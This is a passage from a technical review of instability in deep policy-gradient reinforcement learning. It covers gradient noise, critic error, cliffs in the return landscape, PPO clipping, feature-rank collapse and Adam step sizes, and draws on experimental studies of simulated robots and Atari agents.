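Researchers can save a policy's weights at any point in training and study that policy in detail. They can estimate its gradient with very little noise by sampling millions of extra actions, and test slightly altered copies of the weights to see how the return changes nearby. These measurements can reveal whether poor update directions and steep drops in return occur in real agents. Determining how the run would have gone with a better gradient or a shorter step requires a controlled experiment. Most of the agents in these studies were also trained with PPO or TRPO, which already limit updates to some extent.

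### Gradient estimates from ordinary batches

In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) trained PPO and TRPO agents to control a simulated one-legged hopper, two-legged walker (Walker2d) and humanoid. Each update used about 2,000 actions. At several points in training, they froze the policy, computed ten gradient estimates from separate batches, and compared them with a reference gradient from ten million actions. They measured agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

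The similarity was low with batches of the usual size. It was lower for the humanoid than for the simpler robots, fell as training went on, and was sometimes zero or negative, but the agents kept improving. One reason for the noise is that actions within an episode are not independent. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps, a batch of 2,000 actions contains only two separate attempts at the task, and the number of attempts per batch falls as the robot learns to stay upright longer.

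This qualifies the claim that plain policy gradients fail only because their steps are too large, since a single batch often did not give a good direction. But noise at this level is not enough to cause collapse, since these agents learned well despite it. Ilyas and colleagues say that a poor correlation does not rule out a useful signal.

A simple calculation shows how both can be true if the cosine is, for example, 0.1. The humanoid's policy network has about 29,000 weights, and a random direction among so many usually has a cosine within about 0.01 of zero, so 0.1 is well above chance. A step along this estimate still moves only 0.1 of its length along the true gradient and 0.995 of its length perpendicular to it. If the errors are independent, averaging 100 such estimates raises the cosine to about 0.71. Taking 100 small updates gives much the same benefit, provided the true gradient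 hardly changes in the meantime. A large update moves the policy a long way, mostly perpendicular to the gradient, before the next batch can correct it, so limiting the step also reduces the damage from noise.

Gradient accuracy is also a poor predictor of how well an agent learns. In *Investigating the Impact of Action Representations in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2023), Schneider, Schumacher and colleagues repeated the measurement at 20 checkpoints per run, with PPO agents that controlled robots through torques, target velocities or target positions. In Reacher, where an arm has to reach a target, the agents that learned better had less accurate gradients. The same was true in a walking task for the first 700,000 steps, after which the relation reversed. They also found that training with 100,000 samples per gradient instead of 64 did not always improve performance.

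Performance may affect gradient accuracy as well as the other way round. Near an optimum the true gradient is small, so the same amount of noise changes the estimate's direction more. A skilled agent also encounters different states, some of which may need finer control. A low cosine similarity just before a collapse would therefore not prove that noise caused the collapse.

Some of the noise comes from the estimation method. *Differentiable Discrete Event Simulation for Queuing Network Control* (2024) compares REINFORCE with an estimator that differentiates through the simulator. Across a wide range of queueing problems, the second estimator came much closer to the true gradient with one simulated trajectory than REINFORCE did with 1,000. A noisy REINFORCE gradient therefore does not mean that the return is jagged. The second estimator requires a differentiable simulator, however, which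 many tasks do not have.

There is less direct evidence for language models. *GradAlign* (2026) scores training problems for a 1.5-billion-parameter model by how well their gradients match the gradient from a validation set. Two sets of scores computed from different random samples correlated at 0.30 with 32 responses per problem, 0.49 with 128 and 0.79 with 512. These correlations measure how repeatable the scores are rather than how close the gradients are to the true one, but they still show that dozens of responses per problem can leave a lot of noise.

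### Critic error and the surrogate objective

Ilyas and colleagues also found that in Walker2d, the critic matched its training targets well, even on new data, but its predictions differed from the true expected returns by about 50%. Each target is the critic's own earlier prediction plus an estimated advantage, so a critic can fit its targets closely even when both are far from the true returns.

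Agents with an inaccurate critic still earned almost ten times as much reward as agents without a baseline. When Ilyas and colleagues replaced the critic with one fitted to five million actions from the current policy, the gradient estimates became considerably less noisy, so critic error causes some of the gradient noise. In *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search* (2023), a better critic likewise made gradient estimates for Hopper more consistent.

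However, the comparison with ten million actions misses part of the critic's effect. The reference gradient and the small-batch estimates use the same formula, including the estimated advantages, so an error that the critic makes in every batch appears in both and does not lower their cosine similarity. The low similarity is therefore evidence of sampling noise, and a biased critic could put the estimates even further from the true gradient.

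Ilyas and colleagues plotted the surrogate objective and the true reward along the direction of an update. Early in training, the two rose and fell together. Later, with ordinary batches, directions that raised the surrogate often lowered the true reward. Much larger batches mostly fixed this for TRPO, so noise was probably the main reason its updates went in directions that lowered the reward. TRPO's cap on the KL divergence evidently did not prevent this error. The caps, chosen by a search over settings, were between 0.04 and 0.13 for the three robots, several times the 0.01 used in the original TRPO experiments.

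Larger batches did not help PPO, whose updates still lowered true reward at a sample size that gave a fairly accurate gradient. Sampling noise therefore cannot be the whole explanation. These PPO agents made ten passes over each batch and, unlike the TRPO agents, learned from clipped and normalised rewards. Either difference could have contributed, as could errors in the critic. The plots show that improving the surrogate can lower true reward in practice, as the theory predicts, but they do not isolate the cause.

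### Exact gradients and policy entropy

Researchers can separate the shape of the landscape from noise by using a problem small enough to calculate the gradient exactly. In *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2019) used a five-by-five grid. The agent starts in one corner, and two other corners hold rewards, one larger than the other. A program can sum over all states and actions in this grid, so the calculation has no sampling error and doesn't need a critic.

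About 25% of random starting weights still led to the policy that collects the smaller reward. The return was almost flat around this policy, and a valley of worse policies separated it from the better one. The gradient was already exact, so more samples could not have helped. The landscape alone can therefore keep gradient ascent from reaching the better policy. As in Kakade and Langford's examples, learning stalled without collapsing.

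Ahmed and colleagues then added a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability over actions. With a bonus that shrank during training, no run ended at the smaller reward. The bonus helped by changing the reward landscape. It could not have helped by making the agent explore more, which is the usual explanation, because an exact gradient already takes every action into account.

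Their measurements on simulated robots bear more directly on step size. They moved the weights a distance $\alpha$ in a random direction $d$ and the same distance the opposite way, and recorded the change in return each time. If the return is roughly quadratic nearby, then

$$\Delta^+ - \Delta^- = 2\alpha\, \nabla J^{\top} d, \qquad \Delta^+ + \Delta^- = \alpha^2\, d^{\top} H d,$$

where $\Delta^+$ and $\Delta^-$ are the two changes and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The difference gives the slope in that direction, and the sum gives the curvature.

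For Hopper, the curvature fluctuated widely during training when the policy had little randomness, and much less when it had more. Curvature limits the safe learning rate. On a quadratic peak with curvature $-h$, gradient ascent moves away from the top if the learning rate exceeds $2/h$. A rate of 0.1 is safe where $h = 1$, but where $h = 100$ each step overshoots the top by more than the last. A run can therefore become unstable at a learning rate that has worked well for a long time if the curvature increases.

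The best learning rate for Hopper and Walker was ten times as high when the standard deviation of the actions was 1 as when it was 0.1. The more random policies also ended with two to eight times the reward. Ahmed and colleagues used large batches so that noise would not explain the difference. In HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, extra randomness had little effect on the curvature or the final reward. The landscape can therefore affect how much step size matters, even among similar robots.

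### Cliffs along the gradient

Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022), in *Cliff Diving*, looked for steep drops in return across 27 common reinforcement learning environments, including Atari games and simulated robots. They saved checkpoints of PPO agents during training and estimated the gradient at each one from a million steps of experience. They then moved the weights along that gradient and measured the return at points along the way. At some checkpoints, the return stayed level or rose for a short distance and then fell sharply. They call these drops cliffs and found them occasionally in almost every environment.

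Among measurements, these plots come closest to directly testing the claim that updates are too large, because each plot keeps the direction fixed and varies only the distance. If the return rises before it falls, the direction was good and a long step would have overshot. However, how steep a drop looks depends on the plot's scale, and any peak looks like a cliff if the plot covers a wide enough range. Sullivan and colleagues therefore also tested whether real updates reached the drops.

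They chose 12 cliff checkpoints, where the return fell by at least half within a short fixed distance and by at least a quarter of the range seen across the whole run. They chose 12 others arbitrarily. From each checkpoint they trained A2C and PPO for 2,048 environment steps, ten times each, and measured the return over 1,000 episodes before and after. The table gives the average change in reward. Its first column is the number of steps each parallel copy of the environment contributes to an update.

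| Steps per copy | Learning rate | A2C, cliff | A2C, other | PPO, cliff | PPO, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.000001 | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.03% | +0.03% |
| 128 | 0.0001 | −4% | +2.3% | −0.01% | −0.03% |
| 128 | 0.01 | −0.3% | +2.0% | 0.0% | +0.4% |
| 128 | 0.5 | −8.5% | +1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 2,048 | 0.000001 | −0.5% | +0.2% | −0.1% | −0.4% |
| 2,048 | 0.0001 | −7.0% | +4.4% | −0.2% | −0.1% |
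| 2,048 | 0.01 | −3.9% | +2.9% | +0.1% | +0.1% |
| 2,048 | 0.5 | −3.6% | −0.3% | 0.0% | +0.3% |

A2C lost reward at the cliffs in all eight settings and gained reward at the other checkpoints in seven. With 2,048 steps and a learning rate of 0.0001, for example, it lost 7.0% at the cliffs and gained 4.4% elsewhere. The cliffs can therefore harm a plain policy gradient method and are not just an artefact of the plots.

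The size of the loss does not rise consistently with the learning rate, though. With 128 steps, A2C lost 4% at a rate of 0.0001, only 0.3% at 0.01, and 8.5% at 0.5. If overshoot were the only cause, one would expect a more consistent relation between the two, although a very long step could also land beyond a narrow drop. The two sets of checkpoints might also differ in other ways, such as how much they could still improve.

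Sullivan and colleagues conclude that PPO avoids the cliffs, but their results do not show that it chooses better update directions than A2C. PPO's reward changed by no more than 0.4% at both cliff and ordinary checkpoints, and an algorithm that made no updates would also avoid every cliff. To show that PPO chooses better directions, the test would need to find that PPO improves at checkpoints where A2C's reward falls, and it did not. PPO also did not improve at the ordinary checkpoints, where A2C usually did.

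The rows with a learning rate of 0.5 are especially odd because that rate is more than a thousand times those that Ilyas and colleagues used for PPO, and clipping does not restrain the first gradient step on a batch. An unchanged reward at that rate suggests that something else kept the policy almost still. The results do not include the KL divergence of the updates, so they do not show whether PPO's updates had better directions or were only smaller. Sullivan and colleagues describe the comparison as preliminary and say that it does not identify which component of PPO was responsible. They also note that well-tuned settings should not allow such drops, so the test does not show how often cliffs affect normal training.

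The measured landscape also depends on how the agent learned. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) compares PPO with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and move towards those that raise the return. The paper measures how far the weights can be perturbed before half of the altered copies fail a task that the original solved. This distance was 2.2 to 5.7 times as large for evolution strategies as for PPO, depending on the threshold. Cliffs around PPO agents therefore come partly from where PPO's training leads and partly from the task.

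### Fractal landscapes

At the top of a cliff in the reward landscape, there is still a gradient, and a short enough step is safe. In some control problems, even this may not be true. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) studies systems in which tiny differences grow exponentially, as in chaotic motion. If two trajectories start $\delta$ apart, their separation after $t$ steps is about $\delta e^{\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$, the maximal Lyapunov exponent, is the growth rate of the fastest-growing difference.

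Whether this makes the return jagged depends on the discount factor. The two trajectories differ substantially after about $\ln(1/\delta)/\lambda$ steps. From then on their rewards can be entirely different, but the discount has reduced those rewards by a factor of

$$\gamma^{\ln(1/\delta)/\lambda} = \delta^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{-\ln\gamma}{\lambda}.$$

A similar argument applies to small changes in the weights of a deterministic policy. The return then changes by at most a constant times $\|\Delta\theta\|^{\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the Hölder exponent. For the gradient to exist, the change in return must shrink at least as fast as the change in the weights. When $\alpha$ is below 1, it may shrink more slowly, so the gradient may not exist.

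The critical condition is $\lambda > -\ln\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, it is met when differences grow by more than about 1% per step. If they grow by 2%, $\alpha$ is about 0.5, and making a weight change 100 times smaller may make the change in return only 10 times smaller. Small steps would therefore limit changes in return much less than usual. Better gradient estimates would not help, because there would be no gradient to estimate.

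The theorem guarantees a minimum smoothness but does not prove that the return is jagged in every chaotic task. For instance, if the reward is constant, the return is smooth whatever the robot does. The return is also smooth if the task has a finite length and differentiable dynamics, or if it has finitely many states. A language model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum response length has finitely many states, so the theorem does not apply to it.

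Wang and colleagues tested the idea by adding random noise to a policy's weights and measuring how much the return varied. In a smooth landscape, the variance of the return grows with the square of the noise's standard deviation, so a log-log plot of variance against standard deviation has a slope of 2. For a simple pendulum, the slope was 1.98. For the acrobot, a two-link pendulum known for chaotic motion, they estimated a Hölder exponent of 0.43, and the slope for Hopper was also far below 2. The plots became more jagged as $\gamma$ approached 1. But the tests used deterministic policies with random weights, so they do not establish that trained agents collapse for this reason.

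Wang, Herbert and Gao (2024) partly answered their own objection in *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods*. Policies usually choose actions at random during training. A Gaussian policy draws each action from a bell curve around a mean, so its expected return averages over nearby actions, which smooths out small bumps in the reward landscape. Mathematically, this works like heat spreading through a material until sharp differences disappear. A policy gradient can then estimate the slope of the smoothed return even where the deterministic return has none. Ilyas and colleagues had indeed found a fairly smooth reward landscape for the humanoid once they used enough samples, although they measured it over distances comparable to a whole update.

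The drawback of smoothing is that it changes the objective. In a task where Hopper has to stand still, training was stable with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.5, but not with 0.005 or 5, because too little randomness left the landscape jagged and too much removed the solution. For a simulated quadrotor, which tips over unless its two propellers push equally, the best policy sits on a narrow spike. When Wang and colleagues started training at this policy, performance fell after one epoch and never recovered. They attribute this to the smoothing, which removes the spike from the objective. If they are right, even a perfectly estimated gradient would lead away from the best policy. However, an oversized first update could produce a similar performance curve.

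How much an update changes a policy also depends on the policy's randomness. If a Gaussian policy with standard deviation $\sigma$ shifts its mean action by $\Delta\mu$, the KL divergence between the old and new policies is $(\Delta\mu)^2/2\sigma^2$. A shift of 0.01 gives a divergence of 0.005 at $\sigma = 0.1$ but 0.5 at $\sigma = 0.01$. A KL limit therefore allows smaller shifts as a policy becomes more deterministic, which is when its reward landscape tends to become rougher. Plain policy gradients don't make this adjustment. This supports limiting changes in the policy, but it doesn't establish how often training collapses because there is no limit.

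### Returns after a single update

Another approach is to try many possible updates on the same policy and measure the return after each one. Every update starts from the same weights but uses a different minibatch (a small random part of the data). The resulting returns form the post-update return distribution. A long lower tail means that an unlucky minibatch can badly damage a policy that performs well on average.

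*Moments Matter* (Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer, 2026) builds on work by Rahn and colleagues (2023), who linked instability to updates that pass through noisy neighbourhoods of the return landscape. *Moments Matter* reports that Rahn and colleagues made catastrophic drops less frequent by rejecting updates that led to a worse lower tail of returns. This is evidence that individual updates cause these drops. However, checking updates this way is resource-intensive because each check requires running several new policies.

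Jabs and colleagues looked for a method that needs less computation. They suspected that updates become erratic when the critic's predictions correlate poorly with the returns of the updated policies. They measured this correlation with 10,000 minibatches for each of four simulated robots. They also trained a critic that predicts the distribution of returns, and reduced the advantages in states where that distribution had heavy tails. The last three columns of the table give the standard deviation of the return after an update, averaged over ten runs.

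| Robot | Critic–return correlation | Standard PPO | Rejecting bad updates | Heavy-tail penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.49 | 106 | 89 | 77 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.74 | 265 | 370 | 413 |
| Hopper | 0.50 | 234 | 207 | 58 |
| Walker2D | 0.20 | 799 | 643 | 196 |

The penalty reduced the spread by about 75% in Walker2D, where the critic's predictions correlated least with the returns. It increased the spread by more than half in HalfCheetah, where they correlated most. This pattern fits the suspicion, but only four robots were tested, and standard PPO had its smallest spread in Ant, despite a correlation of only 0.49. That comparison is uncertain because return scales differ between robots. The new critic was not sufficient by itself either, since without the penalty it increased the spread in Walker2D to 1,246.

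A wide spread could also have several causes, such as noisy gradients, a high learning rate or a cliff in the return. All the updates start from the same weights, so they differ because of their minibatches, but how much those differences matter depends on the step length and how steeply the return changes nearby. Larger minibatches at the same step length would test the effect of noise, and shorter steps with the same minibatches would test the effect of step size. Jabs and colleagues report neither comparison.

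## Experiments on step limits and repeated use of a batch

Researchers have run controlled experiments on PPO's clip, the learning rate, the optimiser and the number of passes over each batch, changing one at a time and training new agents with and without the change. Most used simulated robots and Atari games. Most also compared average rewards without counting collapses, and a low average can mean either that an agent learned slowly or that it lost skills.

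### PPO with the clip removed

PPO usually earns more reward than TRPO, which is commonly attributed to PPO's clipped objective. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) tested this explanation in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*. They use the term "code-level optimisations" for nine other features of the standard PPO program that the original PPO paper barely mentions or omits. For example, the program rescales rewards, normalises the agent's observations, gives the networks specially scaled starting weights and sometimes lowers the learning rate during training. Most of these features would work with any policy gradient method.

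Engstrom and colleagues trained agents with and without these features. The table gives average rewards, each from at least 80 agents.

| Algorithm | Step limit | Code-level optimisations | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | clip | yes | 3292 | 2513 | 806 |
| PPO-M | clip | no | 2735 | 2142 | 674 |
| PPO-NoClip | none | yes | 2867 | 2371 | 831 |
| TRPO | KL cap | no | 2791 | 2043 | 586 |
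| TRPO+ | KL cap | yes | 3050 | 2466 | 1030 |

Without the code-level optimisations, PPO did about as well as TRPO on the first two robots and somewhat better on Humanoid. Adding the optimisations improved both algorithms on every robot. The choice of algorithm still mattered for Humanoid, where TRPO+ earned 28% more than PPO. Removing the clip reduced the reward by 13% on Walker2d and made no clear difference on the other two robots.

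The agents without a clip took smaller steps by other means, so these results do not show that step size is unimportant. Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best settings for each algorithm, and the best learning rates for PPO-NoClip were 5 to 7.5 times lower than for PPO and 1.4 to 4.5 times lower than for PPO-M. PPO-NoClip was also tuned more, because its search covered combinations of code-level optimisations while PPO used the standard ones. The experiment shows that a small, well-tuned learning rate can largely replace the clip.

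### Why clipping is not a hard limit

Engstrom and colleagues also measured how far each update moved the policy in Humanoid. The largest importance ratio in the batch consistently exceeded PPO's upper limit, yet the mean KL divergence stayed comparable to TRPO's cap of 0.07. Both can happen at once because rare actions have more extreme ratios. Suppose a policy draws a number from a bell curve, and an update shifts the mean by 0.3 standard deviations. The KL divergence is only 0.045, but an action two standard deviations from the old mean in the direction of the shift becomes 1.74 times as likely.

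The clip fails to keep the ratios within its range because it does nothing on the first step with a new batch and can only switch gradients off after that. The learning rate and the slope of the objective determine the size of the first step. If that step raises a good action's ratio to 1.5, the sample stops pushing the ratio up, but it doesn't pull it back toward the clip limit of 1.2, as a KL penalty would. The other samples in the batch still have gradients and change the same network weights, so they can push the ratio even higher.

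*No Representation, No Trust* (Moalla, Miele and colleagues, 2024) analyses a small example in which the last layer of the network receives a single number for each state, three times as large in state B as in state A. The policy starts at 50/50 in both states, and the batch contains the same good action in each. Any update that raises the action's probability in A raises it more in B. With a clip range of 0.8 to 1.2, the sample from B reaches its limit of 60% when the probability in A is only 53%. The sample from A is still below its limit, so it continues to raise the probability in both states. By the time A reaches 60%, B is at 77%, a ratio of 1.54 to its starting probability.

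If the two numbers have opposite signs, an update that raises the action's probability in A lowers it in B. The action can then become less likely in one of the states than it was at the start, even though it was good in both.

With well-tuned settings, all the algorithms that Engstrom and colleagues measured kept the mean KL divergence under control. In PPO it peaked halfway through training and then fell, while in PPO-M it tended to rise. Both use the same clip, so the code-level optimisations must have affected the size of the updates. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly recommends monitoring the approximate KL divergence to detect destructive policy changes, even with clipping.

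### Several passes over the same batch

The clip matters most when the program takes many steps on one batch. For *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated robots to compare over 50 implementation choices. In one experiment, they compared six policy losses, the formulas that turn advantages into a gradient. For each robot, they drew 2,000 random combinations of a loss, its settings, one of five learning rates and 1, 3 or 10 passes over each batch. They judged each loss by the 95th percentile of its results, roughly the result of trying 20 random combinations and keeping the best.

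PPO was best on four of the five robots and among the best on the fifth, HalfCheetah. The plain policy gradient and V-trace did worst on all five. V-trace multiplies the gradient by an importance ratio with an upper limit, which partly corrects for old data but does not limit how far the policy moves. Its poor results suggest this correction is not enough. Andrychowicz and colleagues conclude that trust regions, which they see in some form in the other four losses, are crucial for learning from a limited amount of experience.

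This is some of the best evidence for limiting updates, but it concerns repeated steps on one batch. Each batch held 2,048 actions, split into minibatches of 64, so even a single pass took 32 gradient steps and ten passes took 320. The plain policy gradient used no importance ratios to correct for changes in the policy since the data was collected. It might have done better taking one step on each fresh batch.

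The comparison may also have put unlimited updates at a disadvantage. The lowest learning rate tested was 0.00003, but Engstrom and colleagues found that 0.00002 worked best for Humanoid without a clip. The score was the average return over all of training, so a stable but slow learner would also have scored badly. The critic matters too. Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025) report large gains for a plain policy gradient from better value estimation.

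Using each batch only once would have slowed learning in these experiments, where several passes were crucial for speed. Part of the harm from repeated passes came from outdated advantages. PPO programs usually calculate the advantages once per batch, before the first pass. Recalculating them before every pass with the updated critic worked best of the four methods that Andrychowicz and colleagues compared. Limiting the policy's movement would not fix outdated advantages.

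Adding a KL penalty or constraint to PPO clearly helped on only one robot, HalfCheetah, and even there the benefit hardly depended on how tight the constraint was. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest that PPO's loss already restrained the policy enough. But their runs lasted only one or two million environment steps, and some collapses take longer to appear.

### Feature rank and dead neurons

Moalla and colleagues trained PPO agents for 100 million frames on six Atari games and for 5 million steps on four simulated robots. They varied the number of passes over each batch, using 4, 6 or 8 for Atari and 10, 15 or 20 for the robots, with five runs per setting and a constant learning rate. Performance collapsed in three of the six games and on three of the four robots, and more passes made the collapse happen earlier. Agents in the Atari games Phoenix and NameThisGame also collapsed with the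 usual four passes if training went on long enough.

The network itself had deteriorated. The last hidden layer of a policy network turns each state into a list of numbers called features, and the output layer computes the action probabilities from them. The Atari networks had 512 features. For a batch of states, the features form a matrix with one row per state. If its singular values in decreasing order are $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots, \sigma_D$, the feature rank is the smallest $k$ for which

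$$\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_k^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_D^2} > 0.99.$$

A rank of 50 means that 50 independent directions capture almost all the variation in the features. At a rank of 1, the features of all states lie almost on a single line, so the output layer has very little information for distinguishing states.

The rank can fall because neurons die. The neurons in these Atari networks output zero whenever their total input is negative, and a dead neuron outputs zero for every state in the batch. It then receives no gradient, so training on those states cannot change its incoming weights. During training, the inputs to the last hidden layer grew larger in every game and robot task. The policy's feature rank eventually declined in five of the six games and in seven of the eight robot tests, which covered each robot with two types of neuron.

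After the collapse in Phoenix, almost every neuron in the last hidden layer was dead. The output then depended only on the constant terms in the output layer, so the policy gave nearly the same probabilities in every state, spread quite evenly over the actions. The policy's average entropy was therefore high, and someone monitoring only that value could have mistaken it for healthy exploration.

Clipping offers little protection at this stage because it treats each sample separately, which works if an update for one state hardly affects the others. As the features of different states line up, so do their gradients, and every update changes the policy in many states at once, as in the two-state example. In the Atari runs that collapsed, the average of the ratios below the clip range fell far below its lower limit around the time the feature rank collapsed. While the features were still varied,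 Moalla and colleagues found no significant relation between the ratios and the condition of the network.

Moalla and colleagues also varied the width of the clip range and found that narrowing it did not consistently delay or hasten the collapse. This is only weak evidence that a step limit is not a sufficient remedy, because the clip does not strictly limit the step.

Recovery failed partly because dead neurons receive no gradient. The policy could also no longer learn to act differently in different states, and each new batch raised the PPO objective less than the one before. In a separate test, Moalla and colleagues trained saved copies of the networks to imitate a randomly initialised network for a fixed number of steps. The error left after this training rose sharply around the collapse, so the networks had lost much of their general ability to learn, known as a loss of plasticity.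 As with the overshoot in the two-action policy, the missing learning signal after the collapse does not explain what started it.

The critic does not seem to have started the policy's collapse in Phoenix, where the critic's feature rank was still high when the policy collapsed. This is only partial evidence, because a critic with varied features can still make inaccurate predictions. In Gravitar, a game with rare rewards, the critic's rank collapsed before the policy's. When the policy and critic shared their hidden layers, agents did better in Phoenix and NameThisGame but badly in Gravitar. Hiding 90% of the rewards in Phoenix made sharing harmful there as well.

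### Limiting changes in the features

Moalla and colleagues then tried to prevent the damage with proximal feature optimisation (PFO). It adds a penalty to the loss:

$$L^{\text{PFO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\sum_t \left\|\phi_\theta(s_t) - \phi_{\text{old}}(s_t)\right\|^2\right].$$

Here $\phi_\theta(s_t)$ denotes the inputs to the neurons of the last hidden layer in state $s_t$, and $\phi_{\text{old}}(s_t)$ the same inputs in the network that collected the batch. The penalty uses the neurons' inputs rather than their outputs because a dead neuron's output is always zero and gives no gradient.

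With PFO, the networks had fewer dead neurons and a higher feature rank, and the ratios strayed less far outside the clip range. None of the 15 runs in Phoenix or the 15 in NameThisGame collapsed. This supports the view that damaged features contribute to collapse. But PFO also restrains how far an update can move the network, so smaller steps could also explain its success.

*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024) describes a simulated ant that learned to walk with PPO. Its average performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode. Most neurons became inactive and the weights kept growing. Continual backpropagation reinitialises the least-used neurons, typically fewer than one per training step. It gives them new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero, so the change does not disturb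 existing behaviour. Agents with this method kept improving for all 50 million steps.

Continual backpropagation does not limit how far the policy moves, so this result is the better evidence that network damage is a separate cause. The agents also used slight L2 regularisation, which pulls weights towards zero. But L2 regularisation alone reduced the decline and still performed worse than the two methods combined.

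### Large steps from the Adam optimiser

Most of these agents used Adam, an optimiser that sets the step for each weight from two running averages. Let $g_k$ be the gradient for one weight at step $k$. Once training has been going for a while, Adam's update is approximately

$$m_k = \beta_1 m_{k-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_k, \qquad v_k = \beta_2 v_{k-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_k^2, \qquad \Delta\theta_k = \eta\, \frac{m_k}{\sqrt{v_k}},$$

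where $\eta$ is the learning rate. A tiny constant in the denominator, omitted here, prevents division by zero. If the gradient stays constant, the step has length $\eta$, however small the gradient is.

The usual settings are $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, so $m$ covers roughly the last 10 gradients and $v$ roughly the last 1,000. Suppose the gradient has been steady for a long time and then becomes 100 times as large. After 12 steps, $m$ has moved about 72% of the way to its new value, but $\sqrt{v}$ has reached only about 11% of its new value. The step is then 6.6 times its usual length, and the KL divergence, if still small, is about 43 times as large. An increase from 0.00001 to 0.001 has the same effect as one from 0.1 to 10. With $\beta_2$ also set to 0.9, the step would never exceed $\eta$ in this example.

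*Adam on Local Time* (2024) reports that such increases in the gradient occur in reinforcement learning. Its remedy, Adam-Rel, keeps Adam's averages but restarts the step count used to correct for their starting at zero. This shortens the first step after the restart to about 32% of its usual length and the twelfth to about 15%, which cancels the overshoot in the example. If the gradient has not increased, the agent trains at a lower learning rate for a while. Agents with Adam-Rel scored higher in Atari and in Craftax, another game environment, but this does not show that Adam had been causing collapses.

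Moalla and colleagues tested the connection more directly by lowering $\beta_2$ from 0.999 to 0.9, as Dohare, Lan and Mahmood had proposed in 2023. In a separate test, they reset both averages after every new batch. Both changes improved the feature rank in Atari, kept the ratios closer to the clip range and sometimes raised performance. Neither prevented collapse, and both led to poor results in Gravitar. For the simulated ant, custom settings for Adam reduced the failure but did not eliminate it. Adam's large steps therefore seem to worsen collapse, but they do not seem to be its only cause.

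Adaptive optimisers have not removed the need to tune the step size either. According to *The Cliff of Overcommitment with Policy Gradient Step Sizes* (Jordan, Neumann and colleagues, 2024), no adaptive method is both free of tuning and able to reach an optimal policy quickly.

### Changing the step size in the middle of training

If large steps keep an undamaged policy from improving, shorter steps should help it at once. Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues tested this in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (2026), using a walking task with 512 different robot bodies. Their version of PPO keeps the new policy close to a running average of its recent weights. The older those weights are on average, counted in minibatch updates, the more this limits the policy's movement.

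With an average age of 16, performance levelled off early. When Beukman and colleagues loaded a policy from that plateau and raised the age to 256, it immediately resumed learning and eventually matched agents that had used 256 from the start. This shows that the network at the plateau could still learn and that its data still contained a useful signal. In the opposite test, a good policy trained at 256 fell to the lower plateau after the switch to 16, which shows that loosening the limit is enough to make a policy lose skills.

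Other measurements fit this explanation. Under a very loose limit, with an average age of 8, the gradients were large and the policy kept changing a great deal between batches without performing better. Beukman and colleagues also tried five learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.003, with and without gradually reducing them, and all did significantly worse than a well-chosen age. Engstrom and colleagues had managed to replace the clip with a lower learning rate, but on simpler tasks and with a different version of PPO.

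Beukman and colleagues do not blame step size alone. They compare PPO to gradient descent on $x^\top x$ in 50 dimensions, with random noise of standard deviation $3/\sqrt{50}$ added to each component of the gradient. With step size $\eta$, the average squared distance from the optimum settles at

$$\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2 = \frac{9\eta}{4(1-\eta)}.$$

The typical distance is therefore 4.5 at $\eta = 0.9$ and 0.5 at $\eta = 0.1$. Without noise, both step sizes would reach the optimum. The plateau occurs only when there is noise and the step is too large for that level of noise, so reducing either the noise or the step size can remove it.

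In Kinetix, a set of simulated physics tasks, Beukman and colleagues collected data from more than a million copies of the environment at once. Performance kept improving for up to a trillion environment steps, while with standard settings it stopped improving before ten billion. More copies provide more data per update, which reduces noise. But the researchers kept the minibatch size the same, so each batch was also used for more gradient steps, and PPO held the policy close to an older version of itself for longer. The result therefore does not separate the effect of noise from that of step size.

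The ant and the walking robots failed in different ways. A shorter step restored the policy in the walking task, but the ant needed changes to the network's weights to keep learning. The effect of data reuse is less clear because extra passes both add gradient steps and make the data older. To separate these effects, an experiment would have to keep the number and size of the steps the same and vary only how often the agent collects new data.

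## Experiments on inaccurate critics

In methods with a critic, each update raises the probability of actions that the critic rates highly. The policy therefore tends to move towards states where the critic's predictions are high, including states where they are too high. If this is what makes training collapse, a more accurate critic should prevent it even when the policy's update rule stays the same.

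### The circular problem

A critic learns from the states that the old policy visited. Suppose its predictions are off by 0.1 in most states and by 10 in a few states that together made up 1% of the old policy's visits. Its average error on the old policy's data is about 0.2. If the new policy spends half its time in those few states, the average error rises to about 5. A safe update needs a critic that is accurate in the states the new policy will visit, but nobody can collect the new policy's data until after the update.

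Sandhu and Parr added this error to the performance difference lemma. Let $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the true expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards, and let $q(s,a)$ be the critic's estimate of it. The true advantage is $Q^{\pi} - V^{\pi}$. Adding and subtracting $q$ inside the lemma gives

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi'}}\big[q - V^{\pi}\big] - \mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi'}}\big|Q^{\pi} - q\big|\right).$$

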